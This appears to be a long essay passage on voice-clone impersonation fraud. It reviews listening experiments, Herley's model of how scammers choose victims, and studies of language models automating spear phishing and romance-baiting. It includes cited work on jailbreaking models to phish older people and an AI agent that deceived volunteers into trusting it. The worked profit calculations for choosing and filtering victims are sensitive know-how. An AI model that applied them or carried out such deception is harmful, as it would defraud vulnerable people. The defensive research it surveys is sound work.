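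This held for likability and agreeableness among 17 students who heard their own lecturer's voice, but only for extraversion among 65 followers of two social media personalities. Kuch and colleagues suggest that the students had a fuller impression of their lecturer because they had dealt with him or her directly, while followers know a media personality mainly through voice and appearance.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. The second experiment tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect, at least one of eight independent tests would still appear significant about a third of the time. The two experiments also used different cloning systems, characters and lengths of speech.

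The followers' comments may be more informative than their ratings. Many recognised whose voice was being imitated and also pointed out where it differed from the original. A familiar listener can therefore identify the person a clone imitates without accepting the voice as genuine. This does no harm in an animated character, since nobody expects the real person to be speaking, but an impostor on the telephone needs the listener to recognise the voice and believe it is real.

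Familiar listeners may also apply a stricter standard. In the pilot study *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), listeners responded faster to the voices of people they knew but rated them lower for similarity, possibly because they compared the details more precisely.

How much a close associate benefits from knowing the voice depends on the call. Lavan and McGettigan note that longer recordings make famous voices easier to identify, and that filtering the sound makes familiar voices harder to recognise. Hearing only a few words on a poor line therefore reduces that benefit.

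### Distraction

Outside a laboratory, people are usually doing something else when they answer the phone. If divided attention made them much worse at noticing fakes, an attacker would benefit from calling when they were busy, whether or not they knew the person being imitated.

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues tested this in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* with 30 volunteers and the voices of four British and American newsreaders, a profession whose voices propagandists have already cloned. Each volunteer first heard a genuine clip of about 15 seconds from each newsreader. They then judged 24 clips with no other task, and 24 while watching digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

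The volunteers were right 68% of the time without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The spread of individual results suggests that the experiment could have missed an average loss of up to about seven percentage points. Accuracy on the fakes also varied more from person to person when the volunteers had a second task, so distraction may make some people less accurate but not others.

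The digits may not have been distracting enough. Only 11 of the 30 volunteers found the listening easier without them, 13 noticed no difference and six found it easier with them. Someone who is driving, looking after a child or frightened by bad news has much more to deal with. The experiment shows that a light task does little harm on average, but it did not test what happens under the pressure of a real scam.

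The same volunteers then judged eight more clips, each played with news footage that did not show the newsreader. Their accuracy rose to 75%, significantly higher than in either earlier condition. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may have helped people concentrate.

Practice is an equally plausible explanation, because the video clips always came last. Average accuracy was 65% in whichever condition a volunteer did first, 68% in the next and 75% with video. The increase from 65% to 68% was not significant by itself, but players also improved with practice in Müller and Choong's game, where they saw the right answer after every clip. Eight clips per person is also little evidence for a general claim about video.

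### Scam scripts and reassuring labels

Scam calls also differ from laboratory clips in what the caller says. *Can You Tell It's AI?* used the opening lines of calls about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Human and AI voices each delivered the four scripts in calm and urgent versions, and 22 listeners judged all 16 clips.

The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. They had three possible answers, including "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so choosing at random would score about 33%, not 50%. A more telling result is that d′ was close to zero, meaning the listeners called human voices AI about as often as they called AI voices AI.

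The listeners relied on hesitations, breathing and emotion as signs of a human speaker. The researchers had written the same "ums" and pauses into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these signs did not help them tell the two apart. Some listeners also answered "AI" whatever the voice sounded like, because they assumed that a bank would use an automated system. A person who thinks this way could notice that a caller's voice is synthetic and still see no reason to hang up.

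This experiment used stock AI voices that did not imitate any particular person. Its results therefore apply to callers who claim to represent an institution, but they do not show whether a worrying story makes people less critical of a voice they know.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, varied the context in which people heard a clip rather than its words. They asked 47 people to act as moderators for a fictitious social media platform and mark any stretch of speech that sounded artificial. They told some participants that the recordings came from a promising new technology, and others that a malicious group was targeting the platform. Each participant also saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips, and about half the clips carried a label saying they came from a verified source.

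None of these cues had a reliable overall effect on how much synthetic speech listeners detected. Listeners spent on average about half a minute less on clips with the label, but their accuracy did not measurably change.

The listeners did badly in every condition. They marked 29% of the synthetic speech when it alternated with genuine speech within a clip, but only 8% when the whole clip was synthetic. Genuine speech in the same clip may have given them something to compare the synthetic parts with. Someone who doesn't know the real speaker and hears only a clone on the phone has no such comparison. The 8% figure somewhat overstates how badly the listeners did, because a person who marked one suspicious second in a ten-second clip had noticed something but received little credit for it.

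The participants also rated fully synthetic clips as lower in quality than genuine ones, even though they left most of the synthetic speech unmarked. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that a listener may feel that something is wrong without acting on it.

### Listeners who have no reason to suspect a fake

Being distracted is different from being unsuspecting. The volunteers who watched digits had less attention to spare, but they knew that some of the voices were fake and that their task was to find them. A woman who answers a call that seems to be from her brother may give it her full attention without ever considering whether the voice is his.

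An invented example shows why this could matter more than distraction. Suppose 30% of cloned calls and 10% of genuine ones have a certain flatness of tone. In an experiment where half the clips are fake, a listener who hears the flatness should put the probability of a clone at 75%. But if only one in a thousand calls that seem to come from Ruth is fake, the same flatness raises the probability of a clone from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and her sister would be right to assume that Ruth is tired.

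The sister hears equally well in both cases but reaches a different conclusion because she starts with different expectations, which can change during the call. If the caller asks for an urgent transfer, and one in ten such requests is fraudulent, the flat voice raises the probability of fraud to 25%, which is ample reason to call back on a known number. Someone close to Ruth may therefore notice more that is wrong with the voice, and may also know that the request is out of character. Someone who barely knows her has less of both kinds of evidence.

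Most listening tests make people more suspicious than a real call usually does, so they probably overestimate how many people would notice a clone. Erscoi and Kinnunen criticize their own experiment for this. They think asking people to look for synthetic speech probably weakened the effect of the reassuring labels, and they call for studies of people who don't know synthetic speech may be present.

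For part of the time, two of the experiments on strangers did not tell listeners that some voices might be AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues left this out when they asked people to compare pairs of clips. Those listeners still accepted clones less often than genuine recordings of the same person, so some of them heard a difference without prompting. But they were listening closely for differences between speakers, which people seldom do on the phone.

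Lavan and colleagues asked participants to rate how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before telling them that some were synthetic. Participants rated the AI-generated voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy. The order matters because people who know that a voice might be fake could rate it lower for that reason alone.

None of these participants knew the speakers, and they rated or compared recordings in which nobody asked them for anything. Staged scam calls between relatives and friends are closer to what a real victim experiences, but only a handful of people have taken part in them.

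## Whom it pays to deceive

An attacker who wants money profits if the people he deceives bring in more than he spends on everyone he tries, which can happen even when most people see through the imitation. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out what this means for the choice of victims. He was writing about email fraud and did not discuss imitations of particular people, but his model needs only a small addition to cover them.

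### The cost of pursuing the wrong people

Suppose an attacker can reach N people. A *viable victim* is someone who would eventually give him what he wants if he pursued them, and the *victim density*, d, is the share of the N people who are viable victims. He gains G from each viable victim he pursues, net of his costs for that person. Anyone else he pursues is an *attacker's false positive*, who takes up his effort and yields nothing. The *follow-up cost*, C, is what he spends on each person who responds, for example on the emails and calls before a victim pays or backs out.

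The attacker can't see who is viable, so he has to go by signs such as a person's job, address or reply to a first message. Let t be the share of viable victims he ends up pursuing, and f the share of everyone else. He gains G from each of d·t·N people and loses C on each of (1 − d)·f·N others, so his expected profit is

N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C].

If he pursues everyone, t and f both equal 1, and he makes money only if

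d > C/(G + C).

When 1% of people are viable, for instance, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

An invented example shows how much the attacker's profit depends on choosing well. Suppose he can reach 1,000,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 is viable, and let G be $2,000 and C $20. The break-even density is then about one in 101, roughly ten times the actual density. If he pursues everyone, he gains $2 million from the 1,000 viable victims and spends $19.98 million on the other 999,000 people, a loss of about $18 million. Now suppose a filter selects 30% of the viable victims and only 0.1% of everyone else. He pursues 300 viable victims and 999 other people, and earns about $580,000, even though he passes over 700 people who would have paid. With this filter, he would still break even if only one person in 30,000 were viable.

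A stricter filter wastes less effort but misses more viable victims. Plotting t against f for every degree of strictness gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which doctors and engineers also use to judge tests and detectors. The curve climbs steeply at first, while the attacker pursues only the most promising people, and then flattens. He earns most at the point where

slope of the curve = ((1 − d)/d)·(C/G).

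If the attacker loosens the filter slightly, he gains d·G·N times the rise in t from the extra viable victims and loses (1 − d)·C·N times the rise in f on the extra false positives. It pays him to keep loosening the filter until the two amounts are equal.

In the example, the best slope is about 10, so loosening the filter pays as long as each additional 0.1% of the non-viable people comes with at least an additional 1% of the viable ones. The filter above is probably too strict. If the attacker's scores for viable and non-viable people follow two bell curves of equal width, as in Herley's illustrations, he would earn the most, about $1 million, by pursuing about 65% of the viable victims and 1.5% of everyone else. But that would take about 15,000 conversations instead of 1,300, so an attacker with few helpers may have to keep the strict filter.

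When viable victims are rarer, the attacker has fewer to find and must also filter more strictly, so he misses more of them. Herley considers an attacker who can tell a randomly chosen viable person from a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker does best with a filter that lets him pursue 82% of the viable people. If 1% are viable, his best filter lets him pursue only 34% of them. A tenfold drop in density therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

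The paper's abstract mentions a more extreme case, in which a tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims a thousandfold. This happens when density falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, with the same ability to choose and a gain of 100 times the cost. By Herley's curves, however, the attacker would have found only about four victims in a population of 200 million before the fall, so the attack was hardly a threat to begin with.

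An attacker learns whom to pursue mainly from his past victims, so when viable victims are rare, he has few examples to learn from. He may also run out of money before his first success. Herley calculates that if a success earns 1,000 times the cost of each follow-up, an attacker who can afford 500 follow-ups has about a 60% chance of finding no viable victim. This figure overstates the danger because it assumes that everyone he pursues is only as likely to be viable as the least promising person worth pursuing. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker chooses as well as in the earlier example, his chance of finding no one is about 30%, which is still a serious risk for a beginner.

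### Why an implausible message can pay

In the fraud that gave Herley's paper its title, a stranger offers the recipient a share of a fortune in return for help moving it abroad, then asks for fees in advance. Herley looked at a website that collects such emails and found that 51% named Nigeria and 34% named another West African country. By then the story was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed only "Nigeria".

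Sending these emails costs almost nothing, but handling the replies takes a lot of work. The wording of the first email therefore filters the recipients. Most people who would have become suspicious before paying laugh at the story and delete it, so the few who reply are more likely to pay.

Suppose the filter in the example above is an implausible message, which draws replies from 30% of viable victims and 0.1% of everyone else. A more believable message might draw replies from 80% and 10%. It would find 800 paying victims instead of 300, but it would also start 99,900 fruitless conversations. The attacker would gain $1.6 million and spend almost $2 million, losing about $400,000, whereas the implausible message would earn him $580,000.

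This shows that an implausible message could be the better choice, but not that real fraudsters do better with one or choose it for this reason. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. He counted the emails sent, and perhaps most of the Nigerian ones came from beginners who earned little, while a few emails that were more believable brought in more money.

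The same article offers other explanations for the Nigerian story. Newcomers may have copied relatives and friends who had succeeded with it. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a fraudster can more easily stage a meeting with a false official in his own country. If fraudsters abroad falsely claimed to be in Nigeria, that would be some evidence for Herley, but they might also choose the country for its reputation for oil wealth and corruption. Settling the question would require records of the replies and payments that different kinds of message brought in.

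A flawed imitation can also act as a filter, though a less reliable one than an absurd story. An absurd story mostly puts off suspicious people, who seldom pay. A cloned voice that sounds too flat mostly puts off people who know the speaker well. Some of them would have asked an awkward question later, so the attacker saves time when they hang up. But Ruth's daughter might have sent everything she had if the voice had been better. A flaw that puts off viable and non-viable people in equal proportion only makes the attack smaller. In the example, halving both response rates would halve the profit. Any benefit from putting people off also shrinks as software makes follow-up cheaper.

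### Adding familiarity

In Herley's model, a viable victim always pays if the attacker pursues him, but an impostor's victim may reject the imitation, or accept it and still not pay. Let p again be the chance that a victim accepts the imitation, and W the average amount the attacker gets from victims who accept it, including those who give him nothing. An attempt is worth p·W − C to the attacker on average.

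For illustration, suppose an imitation deceives 60% of near-strangers and 5% of close associates, and that follow-up costs the same for both. The close associate is the better choice only if

0.05·W(associate) > 0.60·W(near-stranger),

which means that a deceived associate has to be worth more than twelve times as much as a deceived near-stranger. If the near-stranger is worth $2,000, the associate must be worth over $24,000.

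The associate doesn't need to be twelve times as rich, because W also depends on how willing people are to pay. Suppose the attacker asks everyone for the same sum, and half of the deceived sisters send it but only one in 50 deceived strangers does. A deceived sister is then worth 25 times as much as a deceived stranger, so sisters are the better victims even though the imitation fools very few of them. A plea for help may well produce a gap this large, but a routine request to a clerk probably won't.

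The gap in acceptance between near-strangers and friends may also be much narrower than 60% to 5%. In Shi and colleagues' three-minute chats, people accepted the best imitation of someone they knew 44% of the time. If near-strangers accepted it 60% of the time, a friend would have to be worth only about 1.4 times as much as a near-stranger to pay the attacker equally well. Nobody in those chats asked for money, though, and such a request would give a friend a new reason to be suspicious.

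Failed attempts can cost the attacker more than time. Suppose each person who sees through the imitation costs him a further amount H, perhaps because they report his telephone number and he has to replace it. Because the imitation fails more often with associates, the condition becomes

W(associate) > 12·W(near-stranger) + 11·H.

If H is $1,000, the associate in the example must be worth over $35,000 instead of $24,000. The true figure is probably higher, because an associate is also more likely to warn Ruth.

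### Why one pass rate is a poor guide to risk

Researchers often test an imitation on a single panel of judges and report the share who accept it. That share can be a very poor measure of the danger, whether it is an average over everybody or the rate among the people hardest to fool. The invented figures below describe one imitated person, with a follow-up cost of $40 per attempt.

| Audience | People | Share deceived | Average yield from a deceived person | Average profit per attempt |
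|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-strangers | 200 | 60% | $50 | −$10 |
| Acquaintances | 50 | 30% | $400 | $80 |
| Close associates | 10 | 5% | $1,000 | $10 |

The attacker can make $4,000 from acquaintances, who are harder to fool than near-strangers but easier than close associates. The average pass rate of 52% comes almost entirely from near-strangers, on whom the attacker loses money. Someone who tested the imitation only on close associates would find a pass rate of 5% and might wrongly think it nearly harmless.

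The risk can also change greatly while every pass rate stays the same. If near-strangers yielded $100 each instead of $50, the attacker would make $20 per attempt and $4,000 from the whole group, as much as from the acquaintances. Estimating the risk therefore requires a pass rate for each audience and some idea of what its members can give away.

The number of attempts matters as well. An imitation that succeeds 1% of the time looks like a failure in a laboratory, but if an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

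1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The attacker can expect three successes. His 300 attempts cost $20 each, or $6,000 in total, so he makes a profit only if the average success brings in more than about $2,000.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the first 20 people work in the same office and one of them then alerts everybody else, the attacker gets 20 chances instead of 300, and the probability of any success drops to 18%. The attempts can also all fail for the same reason. Suppose the 1% is an average over companies, and the true rate is 10% at the one company in ten where staff release payments without a second signature and zero at the rest. An attacker who makes all 300 attempts at one random company has only about a 10% chance of success.

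A private person may not have 300 contacts whom an attacker can find and approach. The attacker can instead imitate many people and approach a few contacts of each, but then has to prepare a new imitation for every person. An impostor who poses as a celebrity can use the same imitation on millions of strangers.

### Four premises

The argument that an imitation's failure with friends and relatives does little to limit the harm rests on four premises:

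1. Familiarity protects people against the imitation.
2. The attacker can choose whom to approach.
3. People with low familiarity hold enough of what he wants.
4. Failed attempts are cheap and do not warn others.

The evidence that familiarity with a person protects against imitations is better for writing than for voices, where the few experiments with clones disagree. If familiarity turned out not to protect, the argument that attackers do better with near-strangers would lose its premise, but the public would be no safer, because attackers could then target relatives as easily as clerks. The argument could also fail for a more welcome reason, since an independent check can make a near-stranger harder to deceive than a relative. A clerk who has never heard a customer's voice may have to call the number on file before changing anything, while the customer's sister, who trusts her own ears,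 may not check at all.

An attacker can't choose his victim when only one person can give him what he wants. Even when he can choose, it helps him little if he can't tell who would pay. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives the example of an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts, in a population where one person in 10,000 is a viable victim. He has to find signs that are 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else. By the figures Herley cites, even after decades of research and millions of cases, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

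An impostor's task is easier because he can often tell how well two people know each other. A company's website may show that two employees work on different continents, and a pension provider's staff have obviously never met most of its customers. But low familiarity isn't enough. The victim must also control something valuable and be willing to release it, and the attacker must be able to keep it, which he can't do if a bank reverses the transfer.

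What the attacker wants determines whether people who barely know the impersonated person are worth deceiving. Banks, payroll offices and customer service departments hold money and personal data, and their staff deal with people they have never met. A family's savings are more often controlled by people who know one another well. Strangers would not be worth deceiving at a company where only someone who worked closely with the director could release a large payment at the director's request. The same would be true if strangers could release only small sums, unless the attacker could collect a great many of them.

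The premise about failures is the hardest to assess, because an attacker who fails can lose time, equipment or secrecy. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are very visible, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. However, *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024), which covered 12 countries, found no correlation between how many people in a country had encountered scams and what share of them had lost money. Familiarity with scams in general may therefore give little protection. But data from 12 countries could reveal only a strong correlation, and the survey did not test the effect of a colleague warning the office about a particular caller.

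Defenders can also deliberately make failures more expensive for scammers. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who talks to both real victims and software decoys. To collect money, he has to reveal a payment account. If he reveals it to a decoy, the defenders can report it and he may have to replace it. In the paper's simulations, fraud became unprofitable once decoys made up a large enough share of his conversations. That share depends on assumptions about costs and about how well each side can recognise the other.

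The earlier example illustrates why lost accounts matter so much. The attacker with the strict filter earns $580,000. If each decoy wasted only $20 of his time, it would take 29,000 decoys to wipe out his profit. If each one also cost him a payment account worth $500, about 1,100 would be enough, which is fewer than the 1,300 real people he pursues.

Impersonating a specific person carries a further risk because any recipient could contact the person being impersonated, who could then warn the others within minutes. Near-strangers are less likely to have that person's number and often don't know one another, so an attacker who avoids the person's friends also makes a warning less likely. The attacker loses this advantage inside a company, where the security team can alert all the staff with one email.

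### Why many possible attacks never pay

An attack can work on some people and still lose money overall. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two kinds of attacker. The first sends everybody the same thing, so his costs barely rise with the number of people he reaches. Sending ten million phishing emails, for example, costs hardly more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). The second spends time on each person, so reaching twice as many people costs twice as much.

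One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800. If it also cost that much, an attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the American minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for the same money, about 900,000 times fewer. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for the lost reach.

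This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because real spam does much worse than 16%. Herley also cites a success rate of eight in 100 million for emails advertising medicines. At that rate, 350 million emails produce 28 sales. The attacker who reaches 386 people would match that if she persuaded 7% of them to hand over a similar sum. Herley accepts that she could compete when mass attacks yield so little, but thinks it would be hard, and that mass attackers would eventually drive down the value of whatever both were stealing. He thinks she should look for people worth far more than average, which requires that wealth be concentrated among a few people and that she can identify them.

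Mass attacks can fail to pay as well. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why so many people with poor security come to no harm. Some customers use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If 1% of customers use such a password, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, the attack opens one account in a million, assuming the three are independent. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts, so each can expect only a hundredth of the money.

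An impostor can fail because he depends on a similar chain of conditions. Suppose he can find a usable recording for one person in ten, and for one in ten of those he can identify a near-stranger who controls some money. If one in ten of these near-strangers then pays without checking, he succeeds with one in every 1,000 people he considers imitating. If researching each person costs him $5, he spends $5,000 on research for every success, before paying for any voice clones or calls. He can sometimes shorten the chain by starting from a leaked customer list, which already links each name to an institution that holds something of value.

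Variety among victims makes the attacker's job harder still. In an example from Herley's 2012 paper, the viable victims in a large population fall into 20 groups, each needing a different attack. An attacker who would have pursued 34% of the viable victims if one attack worked on all of them should now pursue only about 2%, because the density of viable victims for each attack is a twentieth as high.

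Every friendship has its own jokes, habits and shared history, so what an impostor learns about one is little use for deceiving the next. Thousands of clerks, however, follow the same procedure and ask for the same few details, so a story that works on one will probably work on many others. An impostor can therefore most easily reuse a deception on victims who barely know the imitated person and handle such requests as part of their job.

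The reply also depends on what human effort costs. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to let attackers target many people and still tailor the attack to each. For the same reason, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, doubt that personalisation is still unprofitable.

The reply covers only attackers who want money and will accept it from anyone. Florêncio and Herley exclude people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone who values a particular target for more than money. They quote the security writer Bruce Schneier's advice to consider whether an attacker wants any victim or you specifically. A former husband who imitates Ruth in messages to her new employer doesn't need to make a profit, and he may try only once.

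## How automated conversation changes the choice of victims

An attacker who answers every reply himself has little time for people who will never pay, so an implausible opening message can be worth sending because it puts most of them off. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that language models would remove this constraint. In their view, the slow work of talking people into paying had held fraudsters back, not a shortage of replies. They expected a single scammer with a laptop to run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, in any language. They also expected more people to fall for the scams, because a subtle and flexible story would convince people who would dismiss an email from a Nigerian prince.

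### Follow-up at ten cents a person

Suppose a model cuts the follow-up cost in the earlier example from $20 to $0.10. The attacker can still reach a million people, of whom one in 1,000 is viable, and each viable victim still brings in $2,000. The break-even density falls from about 1% to 0.005%, or one person in 20,000.

| Approach | Profit at $20 per follow-up | Profit at $0.10 per follow-up |
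|---|---|---|
| Pursue everyone | −$18 million | $1.90 million |
| Believable message (80% of viable victims reply, 10% of others) | −$0.4 million | $1.59 million |
| Implausible message (30% of viable victims reply, 0.1% of others) | $0.58 million | $0.60 million |

The implausible message used to be the only profitable choice of the three, but now it is the worst because it saves the attacker almost nothing and loses him 700 victims. Even the best filter adds little. If his scores for viable and non-viable people follow the same bell curves as before, he should pursue about 99% of the viable victims and 45% of everyone else, which earns him only $40,000 more than pursuing everyone.

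Cheap follow-up also makes familiarity matter less, so people who barely know the imitated person and have little to give become worth deceiving. In the earlier table of people who knew one imitated person, the attacker lost $10 on average on each near-stranger, because a 60% chance of getting $50 didn't cover a $40 follow-up. When follow-up costs $0.10, he makes $29.90 on each, or about $6,000 from all 200 of them, the same as he makes from the 50 acquaintances.

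Close associates become worth trying too, since a rejection no longer wastes an hour of anyone's time. But the attacker can still lose a telephone number or an account if the person who rejects him also reports him. With the figures in that table, near-strangers remain profitable until each rejection costs him about $75, but close associates only until about $53, even though a deceived associate yields 20 times as much. An attacker with free labour may still prefer near-strangers, because they expose him less often.

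He would probably not keep the whole $1.9 million, because his competitors can use the same software. If 20 attackers pursued the same million people and each victim paid only one of them, each attacker would take in $100,000 on average and spend all of it on follow-up.

### Trials with personalised email

The ten cents is an assumption, but Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of a personalised first message in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their system searched the web for each recipient, wrote a profile and composed an email for about four cents. The same work took a person about 34 minutes.

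They tested it on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, and counted how many clicked a link. An ordinary spam email got 12% of its recipients to click, an email written by human experts got 54%, and the fully automated emails also got 54%. Letting a person correct the automated emails raised the rate only to 56%. The team published the same results in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026).

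Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The human experts sent everybody the same invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, which suited the students and researchers in the study but would have interested few people outside a university. Participants had also signed up expecting to receive targeted marketing emails.

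Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate what an attacker would earn. The expected revenue from one email is

m·p·q,

where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m the size of the payment. They set m at $136, an industry estimate, and for q they borrowed the median rate at which ordinary marketing turns clicks into sales, 2.35%. An automated email then brings in about $1.72. It costs five cents to produce and deliver, plus a minute of the attacker's time, so he makes about $66 an hour more than the average American wage. A human expert who writes two emails an hour makes $31 less than that wage.

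Developing the system would cost about $16,000. An attacker with Russian living costs would recover that money after approaching about 10,000 people. This number would fall to 2,900 if q were 7.9% and rise to 54,000 if q were 0.6%.

This calculation covers only the first message. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the time it takes to turn a click into money, and that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. By their figures, an average click is worth about $3.20. At the Russian wage they use, $5.47 an hour, paying someone to talk for half an hour with each person who clicked would consume the entire profit. Cheap emails alone would therefore not make such an attack profitable if a person still had to conduct the conversations.

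Later trials found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Their system started with only an email address and used freely available models on the researchers' own computers. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, emails personalised by the system from 10.0%, and emails personalised by hand from 24.2%.

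Humans were clearly better here, but they were expensive. The system's personalisation cost about three cents an email, or roughly 50 cents for each additional click. A person who needed 34 minutes per email, as in the earlier study, and earned the same Russian wage would cost about $22 for each click gained over the automated version.

Czybik and colleagues found public information about only 3,310 of the recipients, fewer than half. Among these, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, possibly because those with large public profiles receive more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. An attacker using such a system would not need victims with long public records.

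In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. A click is still several steps away from a loss. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. The study did not compare the emails with human-written ones, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

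### Tailoring the attack to each victim

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let attackers combine the reach of a mass attack with the care of a targeted one. They define an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Language models could raise the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims.

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on an archive of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model read each employee's emails and correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could exploit. Only the most capable model they tried did this reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. They concede that some of their attacks were too expensive to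 use widely in 2025, but they expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini already found passwords in the emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

Tailoring matters most when victims believe different stories. Suppose the 1,000 viable victims in the worked example fall into 20 equal groups, each of which believes only its own kind of story. Any one story then works on one person in 20,000, and an attacker who told it to everyone would only break even, even at $0.10 per follow-up. If a model can work out from a short exchange which story suits each person, the attack again works on one person in 1,000 and earns almost the full $1.9 million.

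A model will sometimes get things wrong, but Carlini and colleagues think this hardly matters, because an attacker who fails in 10% of attempts loses only 10% of the value. This is true if failures go unnoticed, but if an impostor gets a fact about Ruth wrong, she may warn everyone else he planned to approach.

### Building trust from nothing

The trials described so far ended with a click. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports an experiment on the longer conversations used in romance-baiting. In this fraud, a stranger builds a close relationship with the victim over weeks of messages, then steers them towards a fake investment.

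For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a software agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training. The volunteers thought both were people. Both partners kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

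The volunteers trusted the software more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. About ten agreed to its request, and four to the human's. When the software forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it said it was forgetful, and the volunteers accepted this. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, but by then they had reason to reinterpret anything odd they remembered.

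The evidence for the comparison with humans is weaker than the evidence that the agent won people's trust. The human partners were chatting as part of their job and lacked the months of practice that real fraudsters have. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

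The agent did not have to resemble anyone the volunteers knew. They learned everything about their new friend from the conversation, so they had nothing to compare it with. A week of messages made the character more familiar but did not protect them, since the agent only had to stay roughly consistent with what it had already told them. An impostor who uses a real person's name can benefit in the same way if the victim has never dealt with that person, because the longer they talk, the more the victim's idea of the person comes from the impostor.

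### The work that people still do

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to take part. Their accounts of victim selection largely match Herley's description. Workers had to find out a person's job, family circumstances and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts.

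In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, which are the jobs easiest to automate. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies, but none described a gang that had fully automated trust-building. Cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than model access. A romance that lasts for weeks needs far more text than a brief exchange about a parcel, so the follow-up cost of romance fraud may stay well above ten cents.

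Senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money. Insiders considered this stage too important to leave to software, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If a model brings many more people to that point, the senior staff become the bottleneck.

In the worked example, suppose the model talks to everyone for $0.10 each, but 1% of the non-viable people get far enough for a human to take over, at $20 each. The average follow-up cost on non-viable people rises to $0.30, and pursuing everyone still earns $1.7 million. If 10% get that far, the average cost is $2.10 and the attacker loses about $100,000. He then needs a filter again, but he can apply it after the automated conversation, when he knows much more about each person than he would from a reply to a first email.

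Attackers also have to pay for delivery. Insiders said that social media profiles set up with purchased identity documents cost $70 to $100 each. If a $100 profile lasted for 100 conversations, it would add $1 to the cost of each one, ten times what the model costs in the example. That would cut the profit from pursuing everyone to about $0.9 million. Platforms raise the cost per conversation further when they remove false profiles sooner.

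Fraudsters spread such costs across many victims by reusing the same resources. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102,054 reports from the public and linked over 30% of them to particular campaigns through shared telephone numbers, email addresses, domains and other infrastructure. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 reports. Because of this reuse, blocking one number or domain can disrupt many conversations at once.

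### Models that refuse

Companies that host language models can try to stop fraudsters from using them. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten current models on a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Each model played both seller and buyer in 120 conversations, with the buyer credulous in some and wary in others.

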